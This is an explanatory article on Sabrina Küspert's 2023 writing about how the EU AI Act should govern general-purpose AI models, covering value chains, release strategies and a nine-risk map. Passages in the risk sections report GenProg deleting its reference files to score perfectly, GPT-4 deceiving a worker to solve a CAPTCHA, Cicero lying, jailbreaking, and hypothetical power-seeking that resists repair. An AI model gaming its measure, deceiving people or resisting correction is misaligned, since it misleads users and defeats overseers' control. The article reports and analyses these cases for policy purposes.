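# Sabrina Küspert on regulating general-purpose AI, from think tank to EU AI Office

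## Who is Sabrina Küspert, and what problem did general-purpose AI pose for EU law?

Sabrina Küspert is a German specialist in AI policy. In 2023, while working outside government, she co-wrote two texts on how the European Union should govern general-purpose AI models, which are built to perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. She then joined the European Commission, where she worked first on the negotiation of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and later at the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under that law. Almost everything published under her name on the subject dates from 2023, so the two texts are the main record of her views on the rules from before she joined the Commission.

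*The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, February 2023) examined how a law might divide duties between the companies that make general-purpose AI models and the companies that build on them. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, July 2023) gave policymakers a map of nine risks from these models.

Küspert co-wrote both the July report and the February article, so no argument in either is hers alone. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the Berlin think tank where she was a fellow, published the report. Her co-author, Pegah Maham, directed the think tank's project on AI and data science. Maham had earlier studied how AI specialists move in and out of Germany, and was then developing trust labels for AI with the VDE, a German technical association. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies the social effects of data and AI, published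 the article. The article lists no affiliations and carries a note that the views are the authors' own. Küspert's co-authors on it were Nicolas Moës, who was then working on European AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit, and Connor Dunlop, who was working on EU policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute.

### From consultancy to Commission

Küspert's public biographies start with the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, where she helped set up the global practice for "responsible AI", the industry's term for advice on using AI safely and fairly. She also advised companies and public bodies on new technologies. She then researched trustworthy AI at the University of Oxford. The author note in the July report lists her at Oxford and at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung at the same time. None of these biographies gives a year for her consultancy work or her arrival at Oxford.

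Stiftung Neue Verantwortung now calls itself interface, and the Deutscher Bundestag's lobby-register entry *EU-Gesetz zur künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025) gives both names. It is a non-profit funded by foundations, public money and corporate donors. Stiftung Mercator, a German private foundation, supported the AI programme that produced the July report, and also supported Küspert's next position. According to Stiftung Mercator's profile *Sabrina Küspert*, she held its Mercator Fellowship on International Affairs from September 2023 to August 2024, with a project on the global governance of trustworthy AI. These are the only exact dates in her public career.

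At some point she also became a seconded policy expert, on temporary loan from another institution, "negotiating the AI Act for the European Commission", according to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's profile *Sabrina Küspert*. The profile doesn't say who lent her, and no public source dates the posting. The date matters because if she was already working for the Commission when the July report came out, the report would be the work of someone with a stake in one side of the talks.

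Circumstantial evidence points the other way. The July report's author note mentions the think tank and Oxford but no Commission post. Stiftung Mercator's profile, written for a fellowship that began in September, describes the think-tank fellowship as past and doesn't mention the Commission either. As for how late the secondment could have begun, the law firm Gibson Dunn, in *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023), dates the political agreement on the law to the night of 8–9 December 2023. Bird & Bird reported in *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line* that officials went on settling the legal wording into the new year, with a final draft due by early February. So the secondment most likely began after the July report, in the second half of 2023 or soon after, and overlapped with the Mercator year. An earlier start is possible, however, because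 author notes can be out of date.

Her latest known post is policy officer at the AI Office, where she works on the governance of general-purpose AI and the implementation of the Act, according to her Bennett Institute profile. Her start date is not public. The Commission announced the creation of the office on 29 May 2024, according to Euronews' *AI Act* page, so she is unlikely to have joined much before then. The last dated record of her there is a panel in Cambridge on 7 May 2025, at a workshop on the AI value chain that the Bennett Institute ran with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The agenda, the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *The AI Value Chain* (2025), lists her under "European AI Office". No later public record shows whether she still works there.

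### A product without a purpose

The legal problem Küspert worked on in 2023 rests on a distinction between models and systems, which she and Maham explain with GPT-4. GPT-4 is a model. It consists of a very large set of numerical values, which OpenAI fixed by training on vast amounts of data, and the code that runs the model. ChatGPT is a system, a finished product that uses GPT-4 and gives people a text box to type into. Other companies also build on GPT-4, including the language-learning app Duolingo, whose users may never learn which model it uses.

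In this example, OpenAI is the upstream provider, the company that develops the model and makes it available. Duolingo is a downstream developer, a company that builds its own application on someone else's model. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both, because it sells a finished system built on its own model.

The terminology was unsettled in 2023. The European Parliament called general-purpose AI models "foundation models", a term that highlights that other products are built on these models. "Generative AI" is looser, because people use it for both the models and the applications that produce text or images with them. Küspert and colleagues note that the term "general-purpose AI" entered the debate only in 2021, through an amendment to the draft AI Act.

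The Commission had proposed that draft on 21 April 2021, following the pattern of EU product law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and its duties depend on that use. For example, a toy maker has to consider the risk of children swallowing parts, unlike a maker of industrial saws. The text, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), covered "providers placing on the market or putting into service AI systems". It banned some practices, set requirements for high-risk systems, and added transparency rules for some others, such as systems that interact with people or generate images.

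A company might sell software for sorting job applications and declare that purpose in its instructions and sales material. Recruitment is on the draft's list of high-risk uses, so the software counts as high-risk. The company must then work out what could go wrong when an employer uses the software as intended or misuses it in a foreseeable way, and it must test and document the product before selling it. Each of these steps depends on the declared purpose.

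The same steps don't work for GPT-4, because OpenAI doesn't offer it for recruitment, language lessons or any other particular use. Without a declared use, there is nothing to compare with the high-risk list, and so no set of duties to apply. EU product law assumes that every product has an intended purpose, but general-purpose AI models, as Küspert and colleagues put it, "by definition have underdetermined purposes".

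The draft did cover products built on such models. If the company with the recruitment software had built it on GPT-4, the software would still have been high-risk and the company would still have carried the duties. The gap concerned the upstream developer, who made the model itself. One could reasonably argue that this was not a gap, because harm occurs in use and the downstream developer, who chooses the use, should answer for it. Whether that is fair depends on how much a downstream developer can find out about a model and change in it, which is the main subject of the February article.

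The law could also have kept regulating AI by its intended purpose and required upstream providers to declare one, but this would not have worked. A provider that listed every plausible use of GPT-4 would have fallen into the high-risk category, as would all its competitors, even if most actual uses were harmless. It could have avoided that category by listing only harmless uses, but then regulators would have learned little from the declaration about what customers did with the model.

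General-purpose AI also fitted product law badly because that law works best for a tangible thing that is more or less finished when the maker sells it. Küspert and colleagues point out that a general-purpose AI model can show new abilities later in its life. Maham and Küspert note, for example, that further training on specialised data can make a model much better at answering medical questions. They add that users have got models to solve mathematical problems the models had previously failed by instructing them to reason step by step, and that others have connected models to databases or web browsers. A test on the day of release can therefore miss abilities that matter a year later, and the people who bring out those abilities may have no connection to the upstream provider.

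### The Council and the Parliament respond

General-purpose AI models already existed when the Commission wrote its draft; OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. But few people outside the field used them, and Maham and Küspert observe that policymakers had only recently turned their attention to them. The draft then went to the Council, which represents member state governments, and the directly elected Parliament. These two bodies amend and adopt EU laws.

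The Council of the EU first proposed something close to an exemption for general-purpose AI. In November 2021, its presidency circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), under which putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring the system under the law. In this purely downstream solution, whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would count as its provider and take on the duties.

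A year later, on 6 December 2022, the Council adopted a negotiating position with a new Title IA for AI systems that people can use for many different purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would now extend to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses, but the Commission would first have to specify in a further legal act how they should apply. A provider could still avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

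OpenAI had launched ChatGPT six days before that vote, too late for the Council's text to reflect it. Two months later, it had 100 million monthly users. One market survey that Maham and Küspert cite counted about 300 applications built on general-purpose AI models in January 2023 and more than 800 by July. In spring 2023, the members of the European Parliament in charge of the AI Act acknowledged that progress was "faster and more unpredictable than policymakers around the world have anticipated".

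The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and went further than the Council. It put requirements for the models, which it called foundation models, in the law itself instead of leaving them to a later act. A model's provider would have to show that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and throughout development. It would also have to involve independent experts in evaluating the model. The model would need appropriate levels of performance, predictability, cybersecurity and "corrigibility", which roughly means that people can correct or stop it. The Parliament wanted an AI Office to monitor the models and report every year on their development and use.

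These duties avoid the need for a specific purpose by starting from the model. The provider must consider what could go wrong with a model of this kind across the uses it can foresee, which is a much bigger and vaguer question than what could go wrong when an employer sorts applications with its product. Much depends on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable", since the models had often surprised people who studied them for a living. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that AI would score 13 per cent on a set of mathematical problems by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50 per cent.

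Maham and Küspert summarise both positions as proposals for direct rules on general-purpose AI models. That is accurate for the Parliament but slightly overstates the Council's position, because the Council's rules concerned systems and depended on an act that the Commission had yet to write. But by the summer of 2023 both legislators wanted upstream providers to carry some duties, which the 2021 draft had not required and the final law does impose. The three institutions began negotiating in June, and the July report came out a few weeks into those talks, when the content of the duties was still undecided.

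## Who in the value chain should carry which duties?

Küspert and colleagues published their February article between the Council's vote and the Parliament's. They argued that legislators could not divide duties sensibly until they understood the value chain, the sequence of actors and steps from developing a model to using it in a finished product.

They argue that a general-purpose AI model takes so much data, computing power and specialist labour to develop that most companies will build on someone else's. Upstream providers and downstream developers therefore depend on each other, and each does part of the work behind the finished product. The law, they say, should give each responsibility to "the best equipped actor". But how much an actor can see and change depends on the release strategy, meaning how the provider lets others use its model. A regulator therefore has to know how models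 reach the market before it can assign responsibilities.

The authors never define "best equipped". One of their sources, *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022), a report from the Brussels think tank CEPS, offers a sharper test. It borrows the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", under which the duty should fall on whoever can most effectively recognise a risk and reduce it. Engler and Renda add that one company may have to recognise the risk and another reduce it. A developer can know exactly how its model works but have little idea what customers do with it, while the customers see its effects without knowing how it works. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for dividing duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These can conflict,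 since the company that earns most from a model may have little control over a particular use.

### Two ways to release a model

With access through an application programming interface (API), the downstream developer's software sends a request over the internet to a model on the provider's servers and receives the output. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 and the image generator DALL-E this way. With open-source release, the provider publishes the model or parts of it, and others download, run and change the files. Stability AI and RunwayML released Stable Diffusion, an image generator much like DALL-E, this way.

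| | API access | Open-source release |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model? | The upstream provider | Anyone who downloads a copy |
| Who supplies the computing power? | The provider, as part of the service | The downstream developer |
| How does the provider earn money? | Mainly subscriptions or charges per use | Mainly related services, such as hosting and support, or a paid premium version |
| Who can detect and stop misuse? | The provider, which can log use and block customers | No single company, because the provider loses control of the copies |
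| Who can inspect or retrain the model? | The provider, and customers as far as it lets them | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |

The difference is clearest for misuse. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that nobody can take back a model's weights (its numerical values) once they are public. People can easily remove the safeguards, and thousands of versions without them already circulate.

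Küspert and colleagues describe a trade-off between API access and open-source release. API access allows more safeguards but concentrates control in the most powerful companies. Open-source release lets a wider community study and improve a model, but by early 2023 it had also led to sexist and racist outputs and to lawsuits over copyrighted images. The lawsuits are a poor example, because the copyright problem comes from how companies train models, whether or not they keep them behind an API. *The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (Attard-Frost and Widder, 2023) lists ChatGPT alongside Stable Diffusion among the systems trained on web data, typically without the creators' explicit consent.

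The authors also concede that the two routes overlap. Some providers let API customers retrain a model, and companies often imitate an API-only model and publish the imitation. A provider's control over its API therefore protects the public less than it seems to, because a banned customer can download a similar model.

Other business practices fit neither API access nor open-source release. A consultancy can resell a model under its own brand (white-labelling), and a marketplace can sell or rent out models. A provider can train a model on one client's data, or sell copies of the weights like ordinary software. A customer who buys such a copy holds the model, as with an open-source release, but the public can't inspect it and the provider earns money directly. If a law had one list of duties for API access and another for open-source release, it would be unclear which applied to such a sale.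 The authors didn't know which practices would catch on, so they wanted policy to be adaptable or, "better yet, completely independent from GPAI release strategies".

### An invented example: screening CVs

Under the Commission's draft, a firm with ten employees that sells software for scoring job applications would carry the high-risk duties whichever model it builds on. These duties include keeping records and showing that the scores are accurate.

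With API access, the firm can send in pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. It can also reword its instructions to the model, have a person make the final decision, and save every CV with its score. But if applicants with foreign names still score lower, the firm can't examine the model to find out why, and it can retrain the model only if the provider offers that service. It also pays for every test. Engler and Renda note that such charges discourage extensive routine testing, and that an outside developer can hardly use methods such as adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail.

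The upstream provider has the records of the training data and of its own tests, can correct the model for all customers at once, and can block the firm if it finds abuse in the logs. But it doesn't know what a particular job requires or what employers do with the scores. Whenever it updates the model, the firm's earlier test results may stop being valid.

Now the firm switches to downloaded weights. It can run as many tests as its computers allow, retrain the model on its own recruitment data, and keep one version unchanged so that its test results stay valid. It can also record exactly which version produced each score. But it needs hardware and specialists that a ten-person firm may not be able to afford. It still can't document what the model learned from, because a model's files don't include the training data. Only the provider can supply that record. If the provider later discovers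 a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make the firm install it and may not even know that the firm exists.

So with API access the firm would be responsible for tests and repairs that it can't fully carry out. Engler and Renda expected compliance for high-risk products built this way to be very difficult and "at times functionally impossible". A firm that downloads the weights has the access but may lack the means. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that small businesses may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what they sell. Who is best equipped therefore depends on a company's size as much as on the release strategy. Küspert and colleagues mention computing power as a barrier but don't draw this conclusion.

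### Five challenges, and how far the authors answer them

The article closes with five challenges for legislators, each phrased as a question. Its advice covers what the rules should be like and what regulators will need, but it doesn't assign any particular duty, such as testing for bias, to the upstream provider or the downstream developer.

The authors want a definition of general-purpose AI that rests on evidence and allows for degrees of generality, but they don't offer one. They suggest that better measurement could help and that a temporary code of conduct might be needed in the meantime. A legal definition is hard to write because it has to specify how many tasks are enough and how different they must be. DeepMind's model Gato could perform 604 tasks, but Engler and Renda still preferred to call such models "multi-purpose" because their limits were clear. A face-recognition model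 that both police and shops use does only one task, in two places.

The authors also want the law to distinguish volunteers from companies that release open-source models as part of a commercial strategy, and they want legislators to consult the volunteers about where to draw the line. They don't say whether volunteers should have lighter duties. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023), which introduced a coalition's policy paper, stated open-source developers' fears more directly, warning that the Act might treat upstream open-source projects as if they were commercial products.

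The authors are firmer about what regulators need, calling for strong technical expertise at all levels of government and coordination between regulators and the leading AI companies. They more tentatively suggest an "ecosystem of inspection" in which academics and civil society could assess models independently. They also say policymakers must find ways to involve people affected by AI, including groups usually left out, but they don't propose a method.

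Their clearest recommendation is that regulators keep the rules up to date by watching how the value chain changes and revising their guidance. They also say that requirements for design, quality and reliability should be the same however a provider releases its model, because different requirements would distort the market. Regulators should, however, adapt the methods of compliance and enforcement to each business model.

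The worry about distortion was realistic, as Engler and Renda found a case of it in the Commission's draft. A company that built an AI system to order for a client didn't count as its provider, but would have carried the provider's duties if it had sold the system as software. This gave the company a reason to prefer contract work.

But equal requirements are hard to reconcile with the article's starting point. If duties should follow control, and control depends on the release strategy, then duties should presumably depend on it too. The two ideas are compatible for anything a provider does before release, because it controls the model at that stage however it plans to release it. The law can therefore demand the same tests and documentation for every model. Only the regulator's method of checking would differ, since it could use the provider's logs for an API model and the published files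 for an open-source one.

After release this no longer works. An early Council draft from May 2022 would have required providers to act when they discovered significant trends of misuse. Engler and Renda observed that a provider with an API can block the customers concerned, but an open-source developer can't. The developer could publish a warning as an adapted method, but that wouldn't stop the misuse. Legislators would have to accept less protection against misuse of open-source models or set a requirement that the developers can't meet, and Küspert and colleagues don't say which they would choose. Their wording, "design, quality and reliability", mostly covers qualities that a provider builds in before release, so the principle holds best if read as limited to those. Brown's paper, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published four months after the article, is the better guide for duties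 after release. It advises policymakers to consider how developers release AI systems when allocating responsibility.

### Models or applications

Engler and Renda also reasoned from control, but their rules depend on the release strategy. They described seven arrangements. A company may build AI for its own use, build it to order, sell access through an app or API, sell software that clients train on their own data, sell a system that keeps learning in use, hand a model to another developer for further training, or combine several systems into one. In some of these, no company is well equipped. American colleges, for instance, buy tuition-pricing software from vendors who never see the colleges' data, while the colleges have little access to the code. The principle of the best-equipped actor doesn't settle who should carry the duty in such cases, and the two sides would have to do the assessment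 together.

For high-risk products, Engler and Renda wanted the law to discourage API access and encourage providers to hand over the model itself with thorough documentation. They would have exempted open-source release and made whoever used the model in a high-risk product solely responsible. The invented firm would have good reason to download its model. But according to the February article, the firm may not be able to pay for the computing power, and the provider would lose its ability to spot misuse. Engler and Renda partly accept the first objection, since they doubt that sole responsibility is right where a model needs massive hardware, and they suggest that small firms could rely on outside audits.

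Engler had argued for the exemption a month earlier in a commentary for Brookings, an American think tank. According to the extract in Open Future's *Brookings warns about chilling effects on Open Source AI development* (2022), the Council's rules would endanger open-source contributors and probably wouldn't improve how people used the models. Open-source models also challenge the dominance of large technology companies and help the public understand AI. Küspert and colleagues' distinction between volunteers and companies answers part of this well, because a blanket exemption would cover Stability AI as well as a student publishing a model for free. It doesn't resolve Engler's concern about volunteers, because the article suggests consulting them but proposes no rule for them.

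Other critics objected to duties on models in general. The Center for Data Innovation argued in *The EU AI Act Is a Cautionary Tale in Open Source AI Regulation* (2023) that the EU should regulate high-risk applications and leave the models alone. The law professor Philipp Hacker made a more careful version of this argument in *Stellungnahme* (2023), a statement for a Bundestag hearing that May. He compared models to screws and bolts, which have to meet aerospace standards only if they go into a spacecraft. Hacker argued that formal risk management should likewise apply only where someone puts a model to a high-risk use. Otherwise, he warned, developers would spend money on risks that might never materialise, and smaller developers might drop out of the market.

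The comparison fails in one respect, as the CV example shows. A spacecraft manufacturer can test a bolt and order a better one, but a firm with API access can't examine the model or have it made to a higher standard. Hacker allowed for much of this in the same statement, where he called for minimum standards for all such models, including on data and cybersecurity, and for rights to obtain information along the value chain. His position is therefore close to that of the February article, which also proposes applying some requirements to every model. The remaining disagreement is about whether the provider must assess risks before anyone has chosen a use.

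At the same hearing, Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI said that it must. Muller (2023), in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, went through the draft's high-risk requirements and found few that would be hard for a provider to meet because it didn't know the eventual use. Muller argued that only the provider could meet some of the requirements, and that leaving these to downstream developers would overburden small firms and make them wholly dependent on the provider's help. Muller accepted that a model might then have to meet high-risk standards even when people use it for harmless things. For the CV firm, Muller is right about the training data and the model's internal faults, and Hacker is right about what a fair score means for a particular job. A workable law needs duties at both levels, and the February article suggests this but doesn't say where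 to divide them.

### Objections to the value chain itself

In later work, Attard-Frost and Widder defend the concept of the value chain, on which the article rests, but think that policymakers use it too narrowly and confuse it with a supply chain, in which goods move one way from producer to consumer. In a value chain, as they define it, money, information and knowledge also flow back upstream, and the chain includes the energy, water and minerals the hardware requires. They criticise the EU's rules for leaving hardware out. Küspert and colleagues do describe flows back upstream, in which providers learn from customers' use and adopt improvements that others make to open-source models. But their chain runs only from the provider to the finished product, and leaves out people such as the Kenyan workers who labelled data for OpenAI, whom Attard-Frost and Widder include.

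Lorente (2025), in *Value Creation and Value Capture in AI*, goes further and argues that the value chain concept encourages reductionist accounts of where value in AI comes from. Lorente would analyse AI as three intertwined strands: data, architecture (the design of the model) and computing power. This approach may well explain better why a few companies dominate the field. It helps less with the problem Küspert and colleagues address, because legal duties must fall on people or companies, and a map of actors shows which ones could carry them.

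## Which risks did Maham and Küspert want governed?

The February article covered who should carry duties but included little about what those duties should guard against. In their report of 20 July 2023, Maham and Küspert described nine risks and sorted them by cause, drawing on research papers, company documents and press coverage.

| Category | Cause | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Nobody can fully predict or control how the models behave | Discrimination and stereotypes; misinformation and privacy violations; accidents |
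| Misuse | People set out to do harm with the models | Cyber crime; biosecurity threats; politically motivated misuse |
| Systemic risks | A few companies develop the models, and society adopts them very fast | Concentrated economic power and inequality; ideological homogenisation; disruption that outpaces society's ability to adapt |

Maham and Küspert describe misuse mostly as familiar crimes that models make cheaper to commit. A model can help fraudsters write convincing messages and build the fake websites they often need. A Russian "troll factory" spent more than a million dollars a month on propaganda around the 2016 US election, and models could make such campaigns affordable for much smaller groups. Instead of building a model, criminals can download one, steal one or use prompts to get around a protected one's restrictions.

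Systemic risks, in the July report's sense, would remain even if every model were reliable and nobody misused one. (The AI Act later gave the term a different meaning, tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models.) The models' owners could still collect most of the profits, and employers could still replace staff faster than they could retrain. A few developers could also still train their own choice of values into models that people all over the world use, which Maham and Küspert call "ideological homogenisation". There is no neutral set of values that everyone accepts, so more reliable training would only let a developer impose its choice more exactly.

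One study they cite gave ChatGPT the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, and its answers repeatedly came closest to the Greens. OpenAI had announced that users would be able to adapt ChatGPT to their own political beliefs, but Maham and Küspert feared this would create echo chambers. They don't resolve this dilemma, but they point out that society can't debate a model's values unless the developer discloses them.

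Maham and Küspert acknowledge that the three categories overlap. A model that makes up facts is useful to a propagandist, and biased training data can deepen economic inequality. Safeguards against misuse are themselves unreliable, since users can "jailbreak" a model, which means getting around its restrictions with carefully worded instructions. Maham and Küspert cite one case under both misinformation and disruption, that of a Belgian man who reportedly took his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot.

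### Accidents and the alignment problem

"Accidents" is the broadest of the nine risks, ranging from a factory robot that fails to recognise a worker to the loss of control over some future AI. It also includes most of what Maham and Küspert say about alignment, the problem of getting an AI model to pursue the goals people actually want it to. They see no current solution to this problem and describe several ways it can cause harm.

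A model may react strangely to unusual input. Users had found odd strings of text, known as glitch tokens, that made ChatGPT give bizarre answers to questions it normally answered well. Researchers had also shown that almost invisible changes to a picture could make image-recognition software misclassify it.

A system may also do exactly what its developers rewarded without doing what they wanted. Maham and Küspert give the example of GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software. Its developers scored it on how closely its output matched stored examples of correct solutions. GenProg deleted the files containing the examples and produced no output, so there was no difference to measure and it got a perfect score. Maham and Küspert also imagine a medical version, in which a system that doses a drug learns to give a surge timed to when someone measures the patient's blood, instead of keeping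 the drug's level stable.

GenProg is a good example of how a powerful search can exploit a badly chosen measure. Maham and Küspert present it as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, but it is an evolutionary program, which makes many small changes to a piece of software and keeps the versions that score best. Its behavior is a reason to worry about models like GPT-4, but not evidence about them, because GenProg is not a general-purpose AI model.

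The most serious possibility Maham and Küspert discuss is that a model might seek power as a means to something else. Money, resources and control over people help with almost any goal, so a capable system could pursue them even if nobody told it to. They quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had made this argument two months earlier. They concede that the evidence was "limited to early experimental setups". They mention that researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, had tested models for a desire for power and wealth, but they don't give the results.

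Maham and Küspert describe two cases of deception. During a safety evaluation, GPT-4 pretended to be a visually impaired person to get an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. Meta's Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy against people, explained an outage by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend, a lie with no obvious purpose. Neither model was trying to gain power, so the link between deception and power-seeking is theoretical.

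Maham and Küspert write of "concerns over catastrophic or even existential risks posed by future AI models" and cite British and American government documents alongside Bengio. They never call such an outcome likely, and they give no probability or date. Their own claims are compatible with thinking human extinction very improbable. They say that accidents will become more serious as models grow more capable and autonomous and as people rely on them more, and that competition can push companies and countries to use models before these are reliable.

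Putting catastrophe in the same category as factory robots makes it look like an extreme case of an ordinary engineering problem, which probably made it easier for sceptical officials to take seriously. It also hides the fact that a system that sought power, unlike a faulty robot, might try to stop people from repairing it.

### Why the provider should act

Maham and Küspert begin their case for duties on upstream providers with the same unpredictability. General-purpose AI models are neural networks, whose inner workings even their developers can't properly interpret. Testing helps, but it can't cover every possible input, and good behaviour on some inputs doesn't guarantee good behaviour on similar ones. Meta had to withdraw the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific work, after three days because it made up facts, formulas and articles. Anthropic wrote that "we do not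 know how to train systems to robustly behave well".

Products built on a model inherit its flaws. A downstream developer usually keeps the model's basic structure and may not be able to find deeper faults, even if it retrains the model on its own data. Bias is the clearest example. When Bloomberg journalists had Stable Diffusion generate pictures of doctors, only 7 per cent appeared to show women, although women made up 39 per cent of doctors in the United States. For judges the figures were 3 and 34 per cent. The model had exaggerated a real imbalance, and a company that used it to illustrate schoolbooks would start with the same distortion. But the experiment tested only the model, not the products built on it. Maham and Küspert base their claim that flaws persist downstream on a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, not on measurements.

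Inherited flaws are a matter for public policy because they affect so many people. A biased model can affect applicants at every firm whose software uses it, while a biased recruiter harms the people who apply to one firm. In 2023 a handful of companies made nearly all the leading models, and hundreds of applications already ran on them. Although Maham and Küspert don't say so, this concentration also strengthens the case for intervening at the model level, because correcting one model can improve every product that takes the update.

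Maham and Küspert add that AI kept progressing faster than forecast. Besides the mathematics test on which AI had far outscored the forecasts, they cite a book from early 2021 in which an Oxford computer scientist described understanding a story and answering questions about it as "nowhere near solved". Models could do it about two years later. The consultancy McKinsey had moved some of its 2017 predictions forward by decades. All these forecasts were too cautious, and Maham and Küspert cite none that were too bold, so their examples can't show how often experts err in each direction. But the examples do show that a law based on the abilities of today's models could soon be out of date.

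Maham and Küspert give two reasons why the law should make providers act on these risks. They say providers may be the only ones with enough information, access and expertise to reduce them. They also argue that providers won't do enough voluntarily, because much of the harm falls on users, downstream companies and society at large.

This argument fits some of the nine risks much better than others. It is strong for bias and made-up facts, which arise in the model. Even there, if the provider can't fully predict its model either, the law can reasonably require it to test, document and correct the model, but not to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The argument is weaker for misuse, where the provider's influence depends on whether it keeps the model behind an API or publishes it. It hardly works for unemployment or inequality. A provider can make its model more accurate, but it can't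 retrain the people its model replaces, and a more accurate model might replace more people.

Maham and Küspert call the AI Act an "essential cornerstone" and want it to contain direct rules for general-purpose AI models, but they consider it insufficient on its own. They also suggest education programmes for decision-makers and the public, redistributive policies, industrial policy for trustworthy AI, funding for research on AI ethics and safety, and international agreements. They hoped that the European Commission would make the subject a priority in its 2024–2029 term and that other countries would copy the EU's rules.

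Maham and Küspert list these further measures only as examples, without giving costs or an order of priority or matching them to the nine risks. Some matches are easy to make, such as redistribution for inequality and research funding for the lack of any known way to make models reliable. They are hardly more specific about the AI Act itself, quoting the duties that the European Parliament had proposed without drafting any of their own. The report is therefore much more useful for deciding what a law should cover than for writing one.

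### Biology, agents and jobs since 2023

The July report warned that models could help laypeople develop biological weapons by giving them knowledge and assistance. Its evidence was indirect and included a model that had designed toxic molecules within hours, though these were chemical agents, and a system built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that could plan and carry out scientific experiments. Neither example showed that a chatbot would help a beginner in a laboratory more than a search engine would.

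Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

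So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through most of the individual steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

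The trial suggests that the July report was too quick to assume that people with access to knowledge could use it. But it doesn't show that the danger is small. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their own tests couldn't rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

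The trial also complicates the authors' point about forecasts, because forecasters can underestimate a model's test scores and still overestimate what people will achieve with its help. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the participants with AI and 12 per cent of those without it to complete the core tasks, and both figures were far too high.

Maham and Küspert wrote that "no model or system to date has exhibited signs of genuine agency", by which they meant the ability to plan over long periods and choose the means to a goal with little human oversight. Their closest example was AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 make plans and carry them out. Some users told a version of it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons, posted on Twitter to win supporters and tried to recruit another AI agent, but made no progress.

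That judgement was fair in July 2023 but is now out of date. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found that agents could complete a variety of software tasks with limited human oversight, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The report also found that they couldn't yet handle the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs. Agents have improved considerably since then. Maham and Küspert never explained what would make agency "genuine", so nobody can say exactly when models crossed that line, but they were right that models were heading towards it and should be regulated with that in mind.

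Their prediction about jobs was more cautious. They noted that experts disagreed about how many jobs would disappear, but warned that AI could for the first time replace highly skilled "knowledge" workers, and could do so before governments had set up retraining and social protection. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, looked for such effects in American payroll data up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more.

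Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates when the team first published its findings in 2025. That explanation looks weaker now, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and persists when the researchers control for interest rates. Other doubts about AI's role remain, because the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller difference.

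If AI caused a good part of the gap, the July report was right that office work was exposed and that the change could come before policies to deal with it. It did not predict that the burden would fall on people at the start of their careers. Retraining schemes for workers who have lost a job are of little use to them, because they were never hired.

### A map without probabilities

Maham and Küspert tell policymakers to weigh the risks and set priorities, but give them little help doing so. Their July report has no methods section, doesn't estimate how likely any of the nine risks is, and doesn't rank them. It gives fraud, which was already happening, the same standing as biological weapons, for which they had no actual case. The evidence ranges from peer-reviewed experiments to a single exchange with ChatGPT about rent caps that Maham had posted on Twitter.

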